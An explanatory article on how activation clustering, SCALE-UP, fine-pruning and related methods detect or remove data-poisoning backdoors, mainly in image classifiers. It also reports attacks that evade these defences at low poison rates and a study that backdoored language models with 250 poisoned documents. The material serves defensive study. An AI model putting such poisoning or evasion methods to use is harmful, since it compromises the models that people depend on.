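# Activation clustering, SCALE-UP and fine-pruning: how three defences against data-poisoning backdoors work and where they fail

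## Backdoors from poisoned data, and three places to look for them

A backdoor is behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when an input carries a particular signal, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally, so its owner may never notice. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering some of the examples the model will learn from. The first demonstrations on deep neural networks date from 2017, and most research since then has dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

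Attackers can plant backdoors because few organisations produce all their own training data and models. Training data comes from the public web, crowdworkers or customers, and many users download a finished model or pay someone else to train one. A defender can look for the backdoor in the training data, in the inputs to a deployed model, or in the model itself. Activation clustering works on the training data, SCALE-UP on the inputs, and fine-pruning on the model.

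### How a sticker turns a stop sign into a speed limit

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example. They started with 8,612 US road images whose signs fell into three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings). They then added copies of the stop-sign images with a picture about the size of a Post-it note pasted on the sign, and labelled these copies as speed limits.

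Training adjusts a network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the labels in the training set, whether those labels are true or false. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" differs from other stop signs only in the sticker. To fit that label and still classify ordinary stop signs correctly, the network has to treat the sticker as evidence for "speed limit". It learns to do this in the same way that it learns to treat octagons and red paint as evidence for "stop sign".

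Gu and colleagues tried three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Depending on the sticker, the poisoned networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary images was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so they would have passed a routine test on such images. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

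They also examined the network's activations, which are its neurons' outputs for a given input. In one of the later layers, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a trigger can send an image to the attacker's chosen label, the target class, almost regardless of what else is in the image. Tang and colleagues poisoned a collection of German traffic signs with 200 triggered images, 0.5% of the whole set, all drawn from a single class. After training, the network assigned 54.6% of triggered images from across all classes to the target class, although it had seen the trigger on images from only one class. When they put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class.

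### Labels, and how much poison an attack needs

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning it changes the labels of the altered examples. Its weakness is that anyone who opens the file can see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that such images are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, from worst to best fit with their labels. The first 300 or so contained about 20 of the poisoned images.

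A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, which makes the backdoor harder to plant. If a picture shows a bird and the label is "bird", the network can learn the bird and ignore the trigger. When Turner and colleagues only added a trigger to correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one choice of target class. Their working version also makes the poisoned images harder to recognise, so the trigger is easier to learn than the image's content.

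An attacker may also want a trigger that works only on inputs from certain classes, which is called a source-specific attack. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a corrupt system administrator as the chief executive when the administrator shows the trigger, but still recognises other people correctly when they show it.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish the rate for the whole training set from the rate for a single class. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, describe a clean-label attack that alters 0.05% of the whole set. With ten classes of equal size, that is 0.5% of the target class, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, it is 10%. This difference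 matters greatly for a defence that examines one class at a time, as activation clustering does.

Both percentages can be tiny. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) backdoored a face-recognition system with a success rate above 90%, using about 50 poisoned examples among some 600,000, or less than 0.01% of the whole set.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports the largest experiment of this kind. In it, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish in response to a trigger, although the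 largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that the model processes).

### How researchers score attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. Turner and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class, because a correct answer on those would count as a success for the attacker. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor. A defender who edits the model wants to lower the ASR while losing as little clean accuracy as possible.

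Detectors need a different metric because they score how suspicious each input is. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned input above a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, so a defender who deploys the detector still has to choose one, which can be hard even when the AUROC is high.

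All these numbers hold for the attack tested and may not carry over to others. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### The attacks that serve as test cases

Seven published attacks supply most of the evidence on the three defences:

- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, stamps a small fixed patch on the image and changes the label.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint pattern into the image and also changes the label; the attacker needs no knowledge of the model or of the other training data.
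- The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues puts its trigger on hard-to-recognise images whose labels are correct.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, has no patch or pattern at all: the trigger is a slight warping of the whole image.
- ISSBA, by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, uses an invisible trigger that differs from one image to the next.
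- TaCT, by Tang and colleagues, is source-specific: in one test 97% of triggered images from the chosen class went to the target class, against 12.1% of those from other classes.
- Narcissus, by Zeng and colleagues, is a clean-label attack for which the attacker needs examples of the target class only; on Tiny-ImageNet it reached an ASR of 85.81% with 0.05% of the whole set altered.

The later triggers are also much harder for people to spot. When Nguyen and Tran asked human inspectors to pick out altered images, the inspectors mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% or less for each of four older kinds of trigger.

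### What the defender has to hold

Any of these triggers is fundamentally hard to tell from ordinary content, because to the learning algorithm a trigger is one more feature of the data, like a whisker or a wheel. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The resulting classifier was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. ImageNet also contains triggers that no attacker planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can change the prediction to "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that it can fail where the assumption is false.

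Activation clustering is a defence for people who train a model on data they do not trust. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which needs the untrusted training set and the model trained on it, but no trusted data. It assumes that poisoned and clean examples of one class form distinct groups in the model's internal activations, a property now called latent separability. One test of this is the silhouette score, which measures how well a division into clusters fits the data and is higher when the clusters are better separated. The defence produces a list of suspect training examples. The defender can inspect and remove them, but must then repair or retrain the model.

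A customer who rents access to someone else's model has neither the training data nor the weights. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case using only the labels that the deployed model predicts. The defender brightens a suspicious image by several amounts and computes its scaled prediction consistency (SPC), the share of brightened copies that keep the original image's predicted label. The assumption is that triggered images keep their label more consistently than clean ones. The method does not require clean data, though a few clean images per class can improve the result. It judges individual inputs, but does not remove the backdoor from the model or recover the trigger.

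Fine-pruning works on the model directly. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, assume the defender has the model's weights and a small clean dataset. The defender removes dormant neurons, those whose average activation on clean inputs is at or near zero, and then briefly retrains the model. This should remove the backdoor if it sits in neurons that clean data leaves idle, as the sticker-detecting neurons in the traffic-sign network did. The defender gets a repaired model but does not learn whether it ever had a backdoor. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers and found that only two other defences were used as a baseline more often than fine-pruning.

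The choice of defence depends largely on what the defender can access. A company that trains its own classifier on scraped pictures can use all three if it also has some clean data. Someone who downloads a finished model without its training set cannot use activation clustering. A customer who can only query a model through a paid interface can use only SCALE-UP.

### What the attacker controls

In their overview, Guo and colleagues classify attackers by how much control they have over training. An attacker with full control trains the model, while one with partial control can influence only part of the training done by someone else, typically the data.

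Activation clustering belongs to the second setting. Chen and colleagues assume a malicious data curator or crowdworker who can alter examples and their labels but cannot touch the training process or the final model. Liu and colleagues designed fine-pruning against a far stronger attacker, an outside contractor who runs the whole training and may add any number of poisoned examples, change the training procedure or even set weights by hand. Only the user's own validation data is out of reach. They reason that a defence should be designed for a strong attacker, even though a paper presenting an attack is more alarming if a weak attacker can carry it out.

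SCALE-UP's threat model is less restrictive about who the attacker is. The defender knows nothing about the attack and queries a third party's model, so the attacker could be an outsider who poisoned the data or the supplier who trained the model.

How much a reported evasion matters depends on what the attacker must control. Liu and colleagues' attack gets past pruning by concentrating clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, but it requires the attacker to run the training. Nguyen and Tran's WaNet, in its original form, also assumes full control. When they used ordinary poisoning, their networks tended to learn pixel-level traces of the warping, and an existing detector, Neural Cleanse, exposed them easily. They escaped it by modifying the training scheme. Someone who can only add pictures to a dataset cannot use an evasion that needs control of training, so such an evasion is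 no evidence against activation clustering in the setting for which Chen and colleagues proposed it. TaCT, ISSBA and Narcissus are more troubling because they need only altered data, which a malicious trainer can supply as easily as a crowdworker, so they are relevant to all three defences.

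## How activation clustering finds poisoned training examples

In activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data as usual, then runs every training example through the network and records its activations. If the network has learned the trigger, its activations can reveal which examples contain it. The defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like, which class it targets or whether there is one at all.

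Chen and colleagues released code for the method, and anyone can run it today through the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module.

### From training examples to two clusters

A neural network processes an image in layers. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to combinations of features that matter for the label. The network picks a class from the activations of the last hidden layer, which comes just before the output. For each training example, the defender records these activations as a list of numbers. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues got better detection from the last hidden layer alone than when they included earlier layers. They suspect that low-level features carry little information about poison and mostly add noise.

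The defender then splits the examples by class and handles each class separately. The paper's text groups examples by their label in the training set, but its pseudocode groups them by the label that the network predicts. The results are usually almost the same, since a well-trained network reproduces nearly all of its training labels, but they differ for poison that the network failed to learn. Suppose a stickered stop sign has the label "speed limit", but the network still classifies it as a stop sign. Grouping by prediction would put it among the stop signs, where the defender would not expect it. Guo and colleagues describe grouping by label in their overview.

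A layer can have so many activations that the distances between points become too similar to show which points belong together. The defender therefore compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which re-expresses the data as a mix of statistically independent signals. Chen and colleagues found that ICA worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They do not explain why, but one plausible reason is that a small group of poisoned examples adds little to the overall variation, so PCA may discard the direction that separates it. ICA favours directions along which the data are far from bell-shaped, as data that fall into two groups often are. Using six, ten or fourteen components gave roughly equal results.

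Finally, the defender divides each class in two with k-means, a clustering algorithm. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy. In their experiments, it put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

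However, k-means with k=2 always returns two clusters, even for a class that contains no poison, so the defender still has to work out whether either cluster is poisoned.

### Why poisoned examples should sit apart

A poisoned network can classify both a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign as "speed limit", but for different reasons. The real sign has the features that the network has learned to associate with speed limits, while the altered one has the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show up in the network's activations, even though the label is the same.

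They give two reasons to expect a large difference. First, poisoned examples still look mostly like their source class, the class they really belong to. Second, a successful backdoor must preserve the network's ordinary accuracy, so the network must still distinguish clean stop signs from clean speed-limit signs. Its activations for the two kinds of sign must therefore differ, and its activations for stickered stop signs should stay close to those for other stop signs. Natural variety within a class should produce smaller differences, because training doesn't force the network to separate examples that share a label.

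Chen and colleagues checked this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. When they plotted the activations, the poisoned images lay together, close to the clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another, presumably because the network had not been trained to tell them apart.

The argument for activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples have false labels. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned picture labelled "bird" does show a bird, so its activations have no other source class to resemble. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on dirty-label attacks, which use false labels.

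### Three ways to test a cluster

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes a suspect cluster from the training data, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the removed examples. If the cluster consists of stickered stop signs, the new network should classify them as stop signs, because it has not learned that the sticker means "speed limit". If the cluster consists of genuine speed-limit signs, the new network should recognise most of them, because it has trained on the other speed-limit signs.

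The score is the ratio l/p, where l is the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their training label, and p is the number it assigns to the most common other label. A cluster is probably clean if its score is above a threshold T, and probably poisoned if its score is below it. Chen and colleagues recommend T = 1, so a cluster counts as poisoned when the new network assigns more of its examples to one other class than to their training label. That other class is probably where the poisoned examples came from.

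This test works only if k-means has put nearly all the poisoned examples in one cluster. If many of them stayed in the training data, the new network could learn the backdoor again and give the removed examples their false label, which would make a poisoned cluster look clean. The test also takes a lot of computation, because each check requires training a network. Checking both clusters in each of ten classes separately would take twenty training runs.

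Comparing the clusters' relative sizes takes much less computation. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tend to split into clusters of similar size, while a poisoned class splits into poisoned and clean examples. If a defender believes an attacker could have altered at most 20% of any class, they can therefore treat a cluster containing less than 20% of its class as poisoned. Guo and colleagues put the usable cut-off at 30% or lower, because the poisoned examples have to be a clear minority.

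The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers a cruder version, which marks the smaller of the two clusters as poisonous. On its own, that rule would flag part of almost every class, poisoned or not. The library also has a function for exclusionary reclassification, which rechecks the suspicious clusters, so a defender can choose candidates by cluster size and retrain only to check those.

The silhouette score is a measure of whether the class really consists of two groups. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other examples in its own cluster and b its average distance to the examples in the other cluster. The example's silhouette value is

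(b − a) / max(a, b)

The value runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when the example is much nearer to its own cluster than to the other, and close to 0 when the example lies on the border between them. The score for the class is the average of its examples' values. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison, assuming that the attacker has altered less than half of the class. If it is low, the defender treats the class as clean.

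Ideally, the defender would use trusted data to measure the score a clean class normally gets. For defenders without trusted data, Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. This is low compared with a common rule of thumb, which treats an average score above 0.25 as weak evidence of real clusters and one above 0.5 as reasonable evidence, although high scores are harder to reach in data with many dimensions.

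### A worked example

Suppose 150 of the 1,000 training images labelled "0" are really 9s with a trigger. If k-means separates these from the real 0s as well as it did in the published experiments, it returns clusters of about 850 and 150 images.

The defender removes the 150 images and trains a new network on the rest of the data. In the MNIST experiment with this digit, the new network classified 90% of the removed images as their source class and 1% as their label. In the example, it would classify 135 images as 9s and one or two as 0s, so l/p is about 0.01, far below the threshold of 1.

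Without poison, the same digit split 47% to 53%, so a clean class of 1,000 would give clusters of about 470 and 530. Here the reclassification score was 15.18, meaning that about fifteen images kept their label for each one that was classified as the most common other digit. This score conflicts with the paper's report that 96% of the removed images kept their label, which implies a score of at least 24. Several other scores in the same table have this problem, but the verdict here is the same either way, because 15.18 and 24 are both far above 1.

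The tests that need less compute also work on this class. Poisoning the class lowers the smaller cluster's share of the images from 47% to 15% and raises the silhouette score from 0.08 to 0.21.

### Tests on digits, road signs and film reviews

In their main MNIST experiment, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class, putting a small pattern in the corner of the image and labelling each digit as the next one up. Activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Poisoning 15% or 33% of each class made almost no difference.

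They then clustered the raw images instead of the activations, with the same compression to ten components and the same algorithm. Accuracy fell to 58.6%, while a defender who flagged nothing would have been right about 90% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of the poison caught with the share of flagged images that are poisoned, was 15.8% for raw images and 99.96% for activations. So the pixels alone were not enough to find the poison at this poisoning rate, even on a dataset as simple as MNIST. When 33% of each class was poisoned, the accuracy of clustering raw images rose to 90.8%.

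LISA is a dataset of US road sign images taken from video shot in a moving car. Chen and colleagues sorted the signs into five classes and repeated the attack by adding a Post-it to stop signs and labelling them as speed limits. Detection was perfect with 15% and with 33% of a class poisoned. They could not properly test lower rates because poisoning 10% or less of the target class failed to insert a backdoor.

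The researchers also tested the method on a text classifier that sorts Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into positive and negative. As the trigger, they added a made-up signature to the end of positive reviews, which they then labelled as negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, detection was again perfect. They describe this test as an initial exploration, and it covers one dataset and one fixed phrase.

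They also tested two cases that might confuse k-means. A class with several natural subgroups might split along those lines and leave the poison mixed in, and poison from several source classes might split into its own groups. They poisoned the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, first with images of one other digit and then with images of three. They also poisoned LISA's warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with a mix of stop signs and speed limit signs. K-means separated poisoned from clean images with at least 99.9% accuracy in every case.

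These impressive results all come from attacks that poisoned at least 10% of a class, and the Narcissus attack can work with far less. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that filtering training data works better against attackers who control a relatively large share of the data than against stealthy attacks.

### How well each test picked out the poisoned cluster

After separating the poison, the defence must still identify it, and the three tests for doing so did not perform equally well. Chen and colleagues applied all three to ten classes, each with and without poison. The poison made up 15% of the class in eight cases, 30% for LISA's warning signs and 10% for the negative film reviews.

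| Class | l/p, poisoned | l/p, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 0.01 | 15.18 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 1 | 0 | 8.92 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MNIST 2 | 0.01 | 8.35 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 3 | 0.01 | 6.49 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 4 | 0 | 15.47 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
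| MNIST 5 | 0 | 9.4 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.01 | 23.74 | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| LISA speed limits | 0.13 | 3.54 | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| LISA warnings | 0 | 5.83 | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.01 | 315.5 | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification got all twenty cases right. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, so any threshold between those values, including the recommended 1, would have given the same results. Even the hardest case was clear, because the new network gave almost none of the poisoned examples removed from the speed-limit class their false label, although it classified only 45% of them as stop signs. Chen and colleagues conclude that this is the best of the three tests.

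Relative size distinguished poisoned classes from clean ones well when 15% or less of the class was poisoned, but less clearly at higher rates. The clean digit 4 class and the clean merged class both split 70% to 30%, while the poisoned warning signs split 71% to 29%. A defender who saw only these sizes could hardly tell a class that is nearly one-third poison from a clean one.

The silhouette score was the least dependable. If the defender flags every class that scores 0.15 or more, the test raises no false alarms but misses three of the ten poisoned classes. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 leaves only the warning signs undetected but raises false alarms on three clean classes. No threshold can help with the warning signs, because they scored 0.09 both with and without poison. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that a class consistently scored higher when it was poisoned. Trusted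 clean data, which they recommend for setting the threshold, would not have helped with that class.

K-means separated the poisoned warning signs perfectly, but the silhouette score did not indicate poisoning. A defender who skipped the retraining to save time could have discarded this correct result.

### When the poison is no longer a minority

Judging clusters by relative size can fail completely if the attacker alters enough data. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested a version of the method that uses PCA and flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class. On a set of small chest X-rays, it caught more than 99% of the poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate tested, from 1% to 10% of the whole set. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equal classes, it caught 91.6% of the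 poisoned images when they made up 1% of the whole set and 96% when they made up 5%. At 10%, it caught none, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images.

The arithmetic explains why the same rate can be safe on one dataset and not on another. Let p now stand for the poison rate as a share of the whole set, and q for the target class's original share. If the attacker takes images from other classes and relabels them, the target class grows from q to q + p, and the poisoned share of it is

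p / (q + p)

In CIFAR-10, each class makes up 10% of the data, so poisoning 10% of the whole set makes half of the target class poison (0.10 / 0.20). In the X-ray data, the target class started at 25.8% of the set, so the same rate made it only 28% poison, below the 35% limit.

Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the poison on CIFAR-10. The size rule would have missed it either way, because a cluster of around half the class is too large to count as a minority. A defender could raise the cut-off, but this would cause many false alarms because clean classes also split nearly in half. An attacker has to alter a lot of data to exploit this gap, and anyone who looks at the pictures should easily notice that half a class is wrongly labelled.

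The rule also wrongly flagged images in two of five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, 3.5% of the images in one run and 3% in the other. It flagged none in the remaining three. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. Tamang has no confirmed explanation, but suggests that some of the networks may have picked up on natural subgroups within a class.

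### Checking the clusters by eye and repairing the model

Because the automatic tests can be wrong, Chen and colleagues suggest that a person look at the clusters before acting. For images, the defender can shrink the pictures in a cluster and lay them out as a mosaic, or average them into a single picture. In the poisoned speed-limit class, the mosaic of one cluster was full of stop signs with a Post-it on them. In the poisoned class of zeros, the average image was a 0 for one cluster and a 9 for the other.

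To compare clusters of text, the researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The film reviews labelled negative split into clusters of 4,798 and 479. The larger cluster's main words included "bad", "dull" and "never", while the smaller one's included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature. Reading a few reviews from the smaller cluster would then confirm the poisoning, as they were plainly positive reviews with a negative label.

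To remove the backdoor, the defender can delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, which is to relabel the poisoned examples with their source class and continue training the existing model on them. The trigger then appears with correct labels, so the network learns to stop associating it with the target class.

They tried this on an MNIST model trained on data with a 33% poison rate. The repair took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. Each repair epoch was also shorter, because it covered only the relabelled images rather than the full dataset. On a mix of clean and triggered test images, the error rate fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to 1.6% or less.

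The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes this repair. By default, it runs for up to 50 epochs, with a check every ten, and a remaining ASR of 1% is acceptable.

To relabel poisoned examples, the defender must know their correct labels. Exclusionary reclassification can suggest these, but a cluster containing poisoned examples from several classes needs more than one new label. Relabelling cannot help against a clean-label attack because the labels are already correct, so the defender can only remove the examples and retrain.

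### Why evasion looked difficult in 2018

Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence. To evade it, the attacker would have to create poisoned examples that produce activations like those of clean examples from the target class, without being able to choose the network's architecture or training settings.

Chen and colleagues thought an attacker's most natural approach would be to borrow from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, calculated changes that mislead a particular network. Such changes could make the poisoned training images look like the target class to the network. But they saw no guarantee that the resulting backdoor would work on new images, and thought the network would probably just memorise the altered ones. The attacker might then have to calculate a new change for every input at the time of the attack, which would take much more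 access to the model than sticking a Post-it on a sign and would give up the main advantage of a backdoor.

They concluded that there was "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who can only manipulate data, and added that the question needed further work. They did not test this judgement with an adaptive attack, and it has not held up. The toolbox's documentation now links to a paper on the method's limitations, and NIST lists activation clustering among the defences that proved ineffective against clean-label poisoning of malware classifiers.

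## When poisoned and clean activations do not separate

Activation clustering can miss poisoned examples for two reasons. Sometimes the poisoned examples form their own group, but k-means splits the class in some other way. A better statistical method may then find them in the same activations. In other cases, the poisoned and clean activations overlap so much that they hardly form separate groups, and better statistics help much less.

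In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that both problems can occur when attackers can only alter data, the setting activation clustering was designed for.

### Poison that forms a group and still escapes

Qi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images and ran each test three times. Activation clustering removed all of the BadNets poison but none of the Blended or ISSBA poison. It removed about a third of the poison on average for the label-consistent attack and TaCT.

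After filtering and retraining, the average ASR of the label-consistent attack fell from 93.6% to 62.2%. The defence probably either worked completely or failed completely in each run, since one complete success and two complete failures would give almost exactly this average. If so, a defender who runs the method once gets either a clean model or no protection.

The poison was detectable in all these attacks. SPECTRE, a later method that also works on activations, removed at least 96% of it in each one. The true division into poisoned and clean images also had silhouette scores above 0.25, but a defender cannot calculate those scores without knowing which images are poisoned. The silhouette test in activation clustering can only score the two clusters that k-means returns.

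The main difference from the successful 2018 tests is the amount of poison. If Qi and colleagues used all 50,000 training images, their 150 poisoned images made up about 3% of the target class, compared with 10% to 33% in the earlier tests. With 300 poisoned images, activation clustering removed all of the label-consistent poison and 85.3% of the Blended poison, but still none of the ISSBA poison. In the Blended test, it also discarded 16.1% of the clean images.

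### Why k-means overlooks a small group

K-means tries to minimise the average squared distance between each example and the centre of its cluster. Let s be the poisoned share of a class and d the distance between the average poisoned activation and the average clean one. Giving the poison its own cluster reduces the average squared distance by

s(1 − s)d²

The reduction is about 0.13d² with 15% poison, but only about 0.03d² with 3%. If the clean images vary a lot among themselves, splitting them in half may give a larger reduction, and k-means then leaves the poison inside one of two large clusters. This is probably what happened with Blended and ISSBA. Qi and colleagues' version removes a cluster only if it holds less than 35% of its class, and it removed no images in those tests.

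In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) helped activation clustering by specifying which of the two clusters to remove images from, but it still performed badly. They added 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 clean ones, using a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) was 94.2% without a defence and 82% after clustering and retraining.

With 125 poisoned images, filtering raised the ASR from 62.7% to 84.2%. A filter that removes mostly clean images increases the poisoned share of what is left. This test was somewhat unfair to clustering, however, because Hayase and colleagues removed only a random sample of the chosen cluster, 1.5 times the number of poisoned images, while the published method would remove the whole cluster.

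Separation also depends on the kind of trigger. Guo and colleagues describe work by Xiang and colleagues in which k-means separated the poisoned images perfectly when the trigger was easy to see, but often failed when it was subtle, such as a single pixel. Xiang and colleagues replaced k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the class as a sum of bell-shaped groups and does not need the number of groups set in advance. They then blurred the images in each group. If blurring removes a tiny trigger, the network assigns the poisoned images to their true class, which reveals that they were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, this method caught at least 96.2% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of the clean ones. It would not work for a trigger that survives blurring.

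### Spectral Signatures: scoring outliers

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed giving each example an outlier score instead of dividing the class into clusters. For each class, the defender subtracts the average activation from every example's activations and finds the direction in which the results vary most. An example's score is the square of its position along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks the attacker could have planted.

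This works if the poisoned group is far enough away to stretch the class towards itself, so that the direction of greatest variation points at the poison. Tran and colleagues proved that it does so whenever

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/s

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and s is again the poisoned share of the class. To meet the condition, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 14σ apart with 3%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that would work. Still, the formula shows that Spectral Signatures has the same difficulty as k-means, because a smaller share of poison has to be further from the clean data.

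In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. With 500, filtering left at most seven poisoned images. With 250, it left as many as 57 in one test, but the retrained model's ASR was only 2%. When Hayase and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures against a single-pixel trigger, it removed the backdoor with 500 poisoned images, but with 250 the ASR was still 88%.

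Tran and colleagues also tested whether a naturally varied class would hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added pictures of cars with a trigger and the label "pets". The method removed every poisoned image in all eight tests. A varied class therefore does not always hide the poison, at least when the poisoned images show something as different from the class as a car is from a pet.

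Spectral Signatures has no test for whether a class is poisoned, so it removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, including the clean ones. When Qi and colleagues tested it on data without poison, it removed 15% of the images.

### SCAn: learning how much variation is normal

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to detect source-specific attacks such as their own TaCT. Four earlier detectors had failed against TaCT because they relied on the trigger dominating the activations whatever else the image contained.

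SCAn treats each activation as the sum of two parts. One represents the identity of the class, such as a particular person's face, and the other represents variation within the class, such as lighting, pose or expression. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate that distribution from the whole dataset. For each class, a likelihood-ratio test then checks whether a model with two identities fits the activations much better than a model with one. If it does, the defender treats the class as poisoned.

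K-means has no such benchmark because it clusters one class at a time. SCAn's benchmark is reliable only when classes vary in similar ways, as they do for faces and traffic signs. A class like "pets" contains two identities even when it is clean, so SCAn could wrongly flag it as poisoned.

### SPECTRE: looking where clean data vary little

Poisoned and clean examples often do not separate along the direction in which a class varies most. Suppose they are three units apart along a direction in which clean examples typically vary by half a unit. The gap is obvious in that direction, but if clean examples vary by ten units in another, Spectral Signatures will look there and miss it. Hayase and colleagues found that poisoned examples commonly differed from clean ones in such low-variance directions, and they developed SPECTRE to detect them.

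SPECTRE first compresses the activations to fewer dimensions. It then estimates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the clean data, where the covariance describes how the activations vary together. The defender does not know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE uses robust estimators, which a small share of bad data cannot distort much. Next, it transforms each activation vector h:

h′ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

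This step, called whitening, rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Any direction with unusually large variation is then suspicious. The final score adds up an example's deviations in all directions and gives the most weight to the suspicious directions.

The robust covariance estimate is essential. In a test with 125 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, Hayase and colleagues found none of the poisoned images without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate. In nine tests on label-consistent attacks, each with 62 to 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed all of them. Clustering removed only two to five poisoned images in the tests with 62.

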